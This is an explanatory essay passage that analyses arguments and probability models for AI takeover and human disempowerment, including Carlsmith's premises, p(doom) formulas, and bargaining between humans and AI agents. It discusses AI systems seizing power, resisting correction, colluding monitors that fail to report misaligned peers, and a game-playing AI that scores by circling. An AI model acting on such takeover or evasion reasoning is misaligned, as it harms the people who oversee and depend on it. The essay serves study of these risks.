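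The monitors might be AI systems from the same population. If misaligned monitors never report anyone, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. In this example, the tipping point comes when misaligned variants hold 25% of the population's resources. They die out below that level and take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

One generous agent can't make up for selfish ones indefinitely. Every agent that cares about humans benefits when another agent provides for them, so each prefers to let others give. Agents that give also grow more slowly. If even one agent with some resources falls below the required level of alignment, the human share eventually drops to x_h or less.

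The growth assumption is debatable because companies make more copies of the systems customers will pay for, and those may not be the systems that keep the most for themselves. Mohseni counts a customer who leaves or a developer who retires a bad system as a sanction. That makes P4 easier to accept but less alarming, because an ordinary market in which people could recognise and avoid misaligned systems might satisfy it. The danger would then come mainly from misalignment that nobody could detect.

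### Unequal partners and binding laws

Mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply them with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside far larger partners because their hosts still need them. That dependence makes them only an apparent counterexample to the argument. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated animals that survive live on their owners' terms, and the hope for mutualism was that humans could avoid that position.

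Another objection is that institutions will protect humans whatever the agent values. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that shared laws matter more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce those laws. If humans no longer have any leverage, enforcement must come from either another AI, whose concern for humans then matters, or a constraint built into the agent, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, α becomes the concern that the people who control it have for everyone else.

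### Losing leverage without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose their leverage without any AI system planning to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. In the US, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers who earn wages can pay for what they want.

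If AI takes over these roles, that second source of protection disappears. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, an ideology that killed off its followers would eventually run out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers were gone.

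People would presumably try to stop this, but a remedy in one area could leave them weaker in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens.

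*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, uses the same comparison. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. These two countries better support the worry that citizens would lose political influence than the worry that they would become poor.

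Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth that grow by 3% a year, while AI systems control 1 unit that grows by 20% a year. After 30 years, humans are 2.4 times as rich but control only about half of all wealth. After 60 years, they are almost six times as rich as at the start and control about 1%. They become absolutely worse off only if the prices of what they need rise faster than their wealth.

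*Who's in Charge?* suggests that human workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams were more efficient but their output reflected human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people were still doing some of it.

In Mohseni's bargaining model, a perfectly aligned agent has no conflict with humans, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A system that faithfully maximises a company's profits can still help make workers irrelevant. The two positions are compatible because α measures concern for humanity in general, not obedience to one employer.

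In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also form movements, resist and change their minds. Their expectations can alter events too, as when customers who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. A society that expected to lose control might therefore react violently long before losing it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects instead that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

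Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for people to coordinate resistance. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the administration. This argument explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it must. Timing would matter a great deal, since a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy still needs the strikers.

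### Would an independent agent leave humans alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. As Mohseni reports, Barnett also argues that an agent that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Humans who have lost their power can't obstruct the agent much, and keeping them comfortable may take very few resources.

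Losing power also makes humans easier to attack, though, so what matters is what the agent would gain. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Gain from ending human interference | Gain from human resources | Loss from attacking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are strong | 30 | 10 | 60 | −20 |
| Humans are weak, and the agent wants everything | 1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Humans are weak, and the agent has nearly all it wants | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

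Barnett's argument works in the last row, but not when the agent still has a use for what humans own. Mohseni agrees that an agent that can get all it wants elsewhere would end the partnership but leave humans at their baseline, no worse off than before AI.

The model also makes a pessimistic assumption that favours Mohseni. If bargaining fails, humans can never get more than their pre-AI payoff of 0.63, as though they would have to give up every invention that AI had given them. Suppose they instead kept half the world's resources, along with technology that made those resources three times as productive. Their payoff would then be 0.78, even if the agent made no deal with them and had no concern for them. The agent would still have to leave them that half.

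Mohseni's other reply is that people may care about being able to correct the agent, as well as about what they consume. Suppose control makes up 40% of what humans value, and no gain in consumption would compensate for losing all of it. Suppose also that full human control would lead to a correction half the time, and that the agent would otherwise achieve 80% of its goal. An agent with all the bargaining power would then need an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept full human control. If a correction were certain, the requirement would rise to 0.67. This requirement applies even to an agent with a limited goal, and it doesn't rise with capability.

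### Where Thompson and Mohseni part ways

Thompson and Mohseni both consider a powerful agent that may have no concern for humans, but Thompson is fairly optimistic and Mohseni is not. Their premises differ as follows.

| Premise | Thompson | Mohseni |
|---|---|---|
| Human productivity | Humans stay worth more to the agent as producers than the resources they use | The agent's need for human work can fall to nothing |
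| Humans' outside options | Imposing sanctions, fleeing to a rival or refusing to produce, depending on the case; the monopolist's subjects have none | Whatever they would keep if bargaining failed, which is at most their pre-AI payoff |
| Agent's outside option | Taking everything once and earning less afterwards | Producing alone, at a fraction θ of full productivity |
| Baseline | The loss humans suffer when the agent takes everything | Human welfare before AI |
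| What counts as success | The agent doesn't take everything | Both sides are better off than they would be without each other |

Both models can use the same numbers. Let κ be 100, x̄ be 0.3 and x_h be 0.5. A monopolist that leaves humans just enough to keep working collects 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70 a year in tax. Suppose it gets 100 in the first year if it takes everything. After that it has to produce alone, which brings in 100θ a year. Thompson's condition then gives the discount factor above which the monopolist prefers taxing to taking everything.

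| Independence θ | Yearly tax | Yearly income after taking everything | Discount factor needed for taxing | Can a split leave both sides better off than without each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70 | 40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 70 | 60 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.8 | 70 | 80 | No discount factor is high enough | No |

At θ = 0.6, Thompson and Mohseni are both right. A patient agent taxes people and lets them keep working, so Thompson would say that humanity has avoided catastrophe. But humans get 0.3 of the resources and a payoff of 0.45, so the partnership has failed by Mohseni's standard. The same is true at θ = 0.4 if the agent has nearly all the bargaining power, because it will choose the 0.3 split over the ones that would benefit both sides. In these two rows, the models predict the same treatment of humans, and Thompson and Mohseni differ only in what they compare it with.

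If θ rises above 0.7, even a perfectly patient agent takes everything, as in the earlier tax example. Below 0.7, a strong agent in Mohseni's model continues to pay humans enough to keep them working, much as Thompson's monopolist does. Changing only whether the agent still needs human work is therefore enough to switch between these results. Mohseni recommends that people monitor how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI systems still requires humans, as well as how capable those systems are.

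## Turning premises into probabilities

Nobody knows whether a strong agent would still need human work, so forecasters have to assign a probability to that premise and to every other premise they use. They usually combine these probabilities in a tree, multiplying the chances of successive steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021) concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems, labelled "strategic planners" in the table, also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would affect those plans. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

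| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | People can build strategic planners at an affordable price | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| Incentives | People have good reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of narrow systems may do the work instead |
| Difficulty | Planners that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
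| Damage | Some planners in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may make people act first |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | People may regain control |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems may create a good future |

The last premise is partly a value judgement. Anyone asking only whether humans would permanently lose power can stop one row earlier, at 5.4%.

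Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%, but the report has no new figures for the individual premises.

Both estimates are several years old, and events since then have largely settled the Incentives premise. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is little doubt left that planning is useful. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of disaster at about 10–25% while continuing to build more powerful systems.

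Carlsmith's 65% now looks low, though the timing isn't settled. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will do all economically valuable work better than humans, which is a more demanding standard than Carlsmith's. They also cite writers who think AI has already reached human level.

The other four premises remain open. No AI system has done anything like $1 trillion of harm by seeking power. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, but Disempowerment is about whichever systems exist by 2070.

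If Timing and Incentives were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would be 9.9%. But at least Difficulty should probably rise too. One reason Carlsmith gave it only 40% was that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If strategic planners arrive much sooner, researchers will have less time to learn how to align them. Raising Difficulty to 60% would bring the total to 14.8%.

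### Growiec and Prettner's formula

"P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI will kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Growiec and Prettner build it from four probabilities:

- p₁ (arrival): AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ (takeover): If it arrives, it makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere.
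- p₃ (misalignment): If it takes over, its goals conflict with long-term human flourishing.
- p₄ (non-corrigibility): If it takes over with good goals, it can't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

The formula is

p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

The part before the plus sign covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the part after it covers AI that goes wrong later, for example because its factories emit something that turns out to be deadly and it won't change what it is doing.

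Suppose p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.5, p₃ is 0.3 and p₄ is 0.2. Early misalignment contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%, and later failure contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 5.6%, so p(doom) is 17.6%. The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Term changed | Lower by 0.1 | Raise by 0.1 | Set to 0 | Set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (0.8) | 15.4% | 19.8% | 0% | 22.0% |
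| Takeover (0.5) | 14.1% | 21.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Misalignment (0.3) | 14.4% | 20.8% | 8.0% | 40.0% |
| Non-corrigibility (0.2) | 14.8% | 20.4% | 12.0% | 40.0% |

A small change in the probability of takeover affects the risk most here, and an equal change in the probability of misalignment affects it almost as much. Preventing takeover would remove the whole risk, but ensuring that the AI started with good goals would still leave 8%, because those goals could fail later.

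This ranking depends on the starting figures. Growiec and Prettner give one illustration in which all four terms are 0.5, so p(doom) is 19%. In another, arrival is certain, takeover is 0.8, and misalignment and non-corrigibility are both 0.1, so p(doom) is 15%. Raising misalignment by 0.1 adds only 1.3 percentage points to p(doom) in the first case but 7.2 in the second. Two people with similar estimates of p(doom) can therefore have good reason to disagree about what to work on.

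Changing each term by the same amount also ignores how uncertain each term is. If people agreed that arrival was between 0.7 and 0.95, p(doom) in the worked example would range from 15% to 21%. If non-corrigibility could be anything from 0.05 to 0.9, p(doom) would range from 13% to 37%. Narrowing the range for non-corrigibility would then improve the forecast more, even though a small change in it has less effect than a small change in takeover.

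Growiec and Prettner chose their illustrative figures to match p(doom) estimates that well-known people had already given, and they know of no expert estimates of the four separate terms. Their examples therefore show what someone might have to believe to reach a given p(doom), but aren't independent evidence for that figure.

P(doom) also leaves out some kinds of subjugation. In the worked example, AI has a 40% chance of taking over, which includes a 22.4% chance that humans live well under an AI they can't overrule. That outcome is subjugation unless humans agreed to it, and Growiec and Prettner allow that people might hand over decisions voluntarily.

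### How multiplication goes wrong

A common mistake is to treat connected events as independent. Suppose a takeover requires three safeguards to fail. There is a 50% chance that developers are careless, in which case each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing. If they are careful, each has a 20% chance. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. If the failures are independent within each case, the chance that all three fail is actually 26%, because carelessness weakens every safeguard at once.

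The correct probability of all three failures is 26%. One failure is evidence that the developers are careless, which raises the chance of a second to 68%. After two failures, the chance of a third is about 76%.

Carlsmith avoids the formal mistake by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but he warns that forecasters may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. To estimate Disempowerment, for example, a forecaster has to picture a world where people have already failed to prevent $1 trillion of harm. Those people may be much worse at responding to danger than the forecaster had assumed.

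Another mistake is the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting an outcome into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. If a forecaster is unwilling to give any step more than 80%, the estimated probability of the outcome is at most 51% with three steps, 26% with six, and 7% with twelve, even if all three versions describe the same event.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks this problem helped make Carlsmith's estimate far too low. But it can't explain most of their disagreement, because they also disagree widely about Carlsmith's version with only three premises. Carlsmith assigns these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares assigns them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's two versions give similar estimates, but he tried to keep them consistent,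 so their agreement is only a weak check.

Splitting an outcome into steps can also correct people's tendency to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 account of research that found this tendency. People seem to start from the chance of a single event and adjust too little. Multiplying the chances fixes this when people know the chance of each event, as they often do in gambling, but with AI the chance of each step is itself a guess.

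Multiplying the premises' probabilities also covers only one path to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes before 2070 that involve power-seeking AI. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Soares gives some extra weight to such cases, but Carlsmith doubts that they make up close to half of the risk.

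*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a path without an overt takeover, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. If takeover had a 5% chance and gradual collapse a 4% chance, and the two couldn't both happen, the chance of one or the other would be 9%.

Adding the probabilities of different paths can count some futures twice. If takeover and gradual collapse were independent and could both happen, the chance of at least one would be 8.8%, rather than the 9% that addition gives. Growiec and Prettner's formula avoids this double counting with the factor (1 − p₃). Without it, the worked example would give 20% instead of 17.6%.

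*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates also build up when people add the probabilities of many paths. If ten separate paths each have a 1% chance but a forecaster gives each 3%, the forecaster's total is 30% instead of 10%.

A forecaster can also count the same reason twice. Suppose someone lowers Damage from 90% to 60% because early accidents would make people cautious, then lowers Disempowerment from 60% to 40% for the same reason. But Disempowerment assumes that the damage has happened, so any caution the accidents caused was not enough to prevent it. Without the second reduction, the product of these two premises would be 36% instead of 24%.

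### Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith lists what would have to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list four ways humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
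- Oversight: People reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Only one of these four ways of surviving has to work. To estimate the chance of destruction, a forecaster estimates how likely each one is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies those probabilities. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of working gets about 66%, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each way of surviving, but by a factor of 6,561 for destruction.

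Cappelen and colleagues argue that people who expect little risk have to be surprisingly confident. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI. The chance of destruction then stays below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that this method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could save it. That puts the burden of proof on optimists but doesn't determine the probabilities they assign. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is weak could give alignment a 95% chance. If they also gave a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20% and oversight 40%, the chance of destruction would be 2.2%. Lowering alignment's chance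 to 50% would raise that to 21.6%.

The list may also be incomplete. Thompson's agent trades because humans can punish theft, and this kind of deterrence isn't quite alignment or oversight. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter vastly more powerful AI systems. Still, if deterrence had a 20% chance of working when everything else had failed, it would reduce the probability from 6.25% to 5%.

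*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires every condition on a list, and disjunctive if any one condition is enough. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive. So is the survival-stories model, because destruction requires all four ways of surviving to fail.

Soares prefers to treat *survival* as conjunctive, meaning that humanity needs several things at once, such as enough time and a competent research community. Carlsmith replies that humanity might not need them all, since even a fairly weak research community could succeed if alignment turned out to be easy.

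In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing biases estimates downwards because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe, not on reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If humans still had power in 2070 but hadn't solved the underlying problem, they could lose it in 2075.

The choice of model matters a great deal to someone who has no idea what numbers to use and answers 50% to every question.

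| Model | What leads to catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | All six are true | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | All four ways of surviving fail | 6.3% |
| Carlsmith, three premises | All three are true | 12.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI arrives and takes over, and its goals are bad from the start or go wrong later | 18.8% |
| Survival with three requirements | Humanity lacks at least one of them | 87.5% |

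Answering 50% builds in a strong opinion about the outcome, even though it may feel neutral. One way to catch this is to estimate the probability in several forms and look for the reason if the results disagree.

The forms must also describe the same outcome. Carlsmith asks about permanent disempowerment by 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They also count humanity as surviving if AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, while Carlsmith could count the same world as a catastrophe.

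### What a range is worth

People have no past cases to go by, so their estimates of p(doom) vary enormously. Axios reports that Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10–20% but calls such figures "a wild guess". Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%.

Carlsmith's low and high estimates for his premises give a range of about 1% to 40%. This isn't a confidence interval, because we have no record of past cases to show how often such a range contains the truth. The extremes make most sense if one mistake, such as a general tendency to underestimate AI, could affect every premise. If the mistakes were unrelated, some would cancel out and the range would be narrower.

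In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 40%. The average is 4.45%, although the risk is probably 0.5%. Someone betting on whether the catastrophe will happen should still use the average, but someone choosing what to research may gain more by finding out which risk is the true one, because the right response to each could be very different.

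A wide range of risk estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of losing 1,000 units. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so every figure between 1% and 40% supports it. If it cost 100 units, the risk would have to be above 20%, and the decision would depend on where in that range the risk lies.

Growiec and Prettner take a similar approach on a larger scale and ask how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to remove the risk. They find that even a low risk justifies substantial spending on safety. If some risk would remain, their planner may also prefer not to develop the AI, unless the benefits of consumption can grow without limit.

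*A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that policymakers benefit more from knowing the precursors to a catastrophe than from the details of p(doom) forecasts. In Carlsmith's model, one precursor might be that systems which pass safety tests often seek power once companies deploy them. If this raised Difficulty to 60% and Damage to 80%, his 2021 total would rise from 5.1% to 9.5%. A forecaster who started with different figures should also revise their total upwards.

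## Checking validity, hidden premises and realism

If an argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, the total probability is worthless, however carefully a forecaster chose the probability of each premise. Anyone can check validity by writing the argument as a numbered list and looking for a case in which every premise is true but the conclusion is false. Such a case often reveals an unstated premise.

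The premises must also be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. In standard logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion. Suppose someone assumes that an agent obeys every order, that a human orders it to stop, and that the agent carries on. They could then validly derive both that the agent will rule the world and that it won't.

### What a proof assistant can check

In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) used software to make both checks on part of the debate about climate engineering (large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming). They entered the arguments into Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Some of its tools search for a proof that the conclusion follows from the premises. Another, Nitpick, searches for a countermodel, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion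 is false. It can also search for a case where all the premises are true, which would show that they are consistent.

One argument against climate engineering is that stopping it abruptly would cause catastrophic climate change. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the unstated premise that people might stop it abruptly, and used the software to confirm that a catastrophe was then possible. But critics use this argument to show that climate engineering is morally wrong, and Nitpick found a countermodel in which a catastrophe is possible but climate engineering is not wrong. The argument becomes valid if one adds the premise that climate engineering is wrong if it might be catastrophic.

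This premise is easy to overlook. It is also hard to defend, because a general version of it would condemn leaving the climate alone, which might also be catastrophic. The software showed that the argument lacked a premise and that this one would complete it, but it couldn't determine whether the premise was true.

Nitpick also found a gap that most readers would miss in another argument. Its premises are that our institutions might be unable to control a risky technology over long periods, and that if they are unable, a catastrophe is possible. These premises show only that a catastrophe *might be possible*. To conclude that it *is* possible, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to assume that whatever is possibly possible is possible.

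They found a hidden premise on the other side of the debate as well. Defenders of climate engineering reply that cutting emissions is also irreversible and has unforeseen side effects. This is meant to refute the principle that interventions with these features are wrong, but a critic could keep the principle and conclude that cutting emissions is wrong too. The reply works only with the added premise that cutting emissions isn't wrong.

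People still had to translate the prose into logic and think of plausible missing premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller aimed for charitable readings, which make an argument valid without contradictory or unnecessary premises. They also changed how two of the original arguments connect, because they thought this matched the wording better. Another reader might have produced a different reconstruction, which the software could also have checked.

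Validity alone is also unimpressive, because one can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, so is the conclusion". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a similar form to the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The first premise is that such talk has certain effects, including more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives, and the second is that if it has these effects, it is a distraction. The conclusion follows, but they doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better, and that extra money could help people tackle present and future harms at once.

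### Where public figures disagree about AI risk

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to find stated and unstated premises in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests usually stated their facts and forecasts but left about two-fifths of their value judgements and definitions unstated.

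To study disagreement about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models assessed whether one person could hold both conclusions, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They then looked for the conflicting premises behind each contradiction. A conflict counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on another conflict.

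| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems could stop one that goes rogue | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Past technologies led people to develop countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

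The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. So the guests mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what, and less often about present facts or values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and whether past countermeasures are any guide to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

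Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they found others that the models had missed. In June 2026, after the models had produced new output from the same summaries, the students had reservations about 4 of 200. But language models had written the summaries, so the students could have approved arguments that matched a summary that misrepresented its source.

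The findings in the table also depend on locating the conflicts, a later step that this check didn't cover. For existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict in 74% of cases and agreed on its exact location in 60%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. This level of agreement makes the broad pattern credible, but it is too low to trust every individual comparison. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with a person, since models can make the same mistake.

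The 7,526 disagreeing pairs came from only 193 conclusions, so they were far from independent. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and the four differences in the table remained. They also cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked together for months. In that project, too, the disagreement was traced mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

The pattern might not hold for subjugation. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people may disagree about whether prosperous humans under an AI ruler have lost anything important. In the podcast debate about AI and human relationships, values and definitions seemed to matter more, but Koçak and colleagues had too small a sample to be confident of this.

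### "It is smarter, so it will rule us"

This argument has one stated premise, that an AI will be smarter than humans. Here, ruling people means controlling their decisions without their consent. One can repair the argument by searching for counterexamples by hand, as Nitpick does automatically. One imagines a case in which the AI is smarter but doesn't rule, adds a premise that excludes it, and repeats this until no such cases are left.

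| Case in which the AI doesn't rule | Premise that excludes it |
|---|---|
| It is brilliant, but people control its electricity and can switch it off | Being smarter makes it able to rule |
| It could rule, but gets more of what it wants by trading | It prefers ruling to its other options |
| It could rule and would like to, but wrongly expects to fail | It would know that it could |
| It knows it could and prefers to, but doesn't act on its preferences | It does what it prefers |

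The full argument then reads:

- (P1) At some time, an AI will be smarter than every human.
- (P2) Any AI smarter than every human could rule people, even if they resisted.
- (P3) At that time, given everything it cares about, the AI will prefer ruling people to every other option it has.
- (P4) If the AI could rule people, it would know this.
- (P5) An AI that could do something, knows that it could, and prefers it to every other option will do it.
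- (C) So an AI will rule people.

This argument is valid. If P4 were simply that the AI will know it could rule, P1 and P2 would be unnecessary, since nobody can know something false. The argument would have nothing to do with being smarter.

P2 needs support because the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Swoboda and colleagues argue for it when discussing whether humans could switch off a superintelligence. They use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. These domains include planning and persuasion, so such a system might make money on financial markets, shape public opinion and find resources without human help.

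A broad definition like this makes P2 more plausible but P1 harder to establish. Suppose someone supports P1 by pointing to an AI that beats every mathematician, then supports P2 by saying that a smarter AI would be a master of persuasion. "Smarter" has changed meaning between the premises, so the argument is invalid again, even though the wording is the same.

Many of the models in earlier sections differ on P3. Instrumental convergence, if it holds, gives the AI a reason to want *some* power. P3 also requires that nothing else the AI cares about outweighs that reason, and that no alternative, such as trade, is better. Thorstad's objection that an agent can value power without giving up everything else to get it applies to P3.

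The premises also have to be consistent. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his podcast argument, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that arguments for AI catastrophe contradict themselves because they describe systems clever enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would lead them astray. A single possible case in which both descriptions are true is enough to answer this charge. A route planner set to the wrong town, for example, can still find the best route there. A much cleverer system might notice the mistake, but it could notice that people meant something else without caring about what they meant. Andreessen might still be right that such systems are unlikely, but that is a forecast and doesn't show that the premises are inconsistent.

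### What a realistic model would need

A valid argument with consistent premises can still rest on a model that leaves out whatever matters most. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a rocket. Alice aims her rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the question with a model.

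The model can leave out some details, such as the colour of the rocket and perhaps even the Earth's atmosphere. But it must include the direction of the rocket and of the Moon, allow the Moon to move, and represent how long the journey takes. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will land every time, and Alice and Bob will learn nothing about Bob's argument.

These conditions can rule a model out, but a model that meets them can still be inadequate. For example, the Moon takes about an hour to move by its own width, so an impossibly fast rocket aimed at its position at launch would still hit it if it arrived within a few minutes. A model that left out the Moon's size couldn't show this.

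Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to an argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument has four steps: (1) people can't specify their values perfectly; (2) an agent with an imperfect goal has reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources; (3) humans can't survive this if it goes far enough; and (4) a sufficiently powerful agent could get round any restrictions, as the robot did with the chalk circle. They derive one condition from each step (NC1 to NC4) and add two that would apply to any argument.

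- **NC0, an attempt at accuracy:** People must have designed or chosen the model mainly because it represents the subject reasonably well. The rules of chess are a good model of chess but a poor one of a medieval war.
- **NC1, no ready-made human values:** Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, can't be basic elements of the model. If the agent has two buttons marked "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying what people want has disappeared.
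- **NC2, a world that can come apart:** The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. Most virtual meeting rooms fail, because the furniture does nothing.
- **NC3, extinction is possible:** Some outcome must represent the end of humanity. A boat-racing game in which the captain might drown isn't enough.
- **NC4, ways round restrictions:** The model must contain at least one of four things: other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the world, or possibilities that the designer didn't know about. A game of Diplomacy against clever humans provides the first. A boat-racing game provided a little of the fourth when an AI discovered that it could score by going round in circles.
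- **FS, formal solvability:** An outstanding team of experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. They could do this for simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world.

The real world meets every condition except FS. A model that fails FS can still be useful for experiments, but nobody can prove much about what an agent in it would do.

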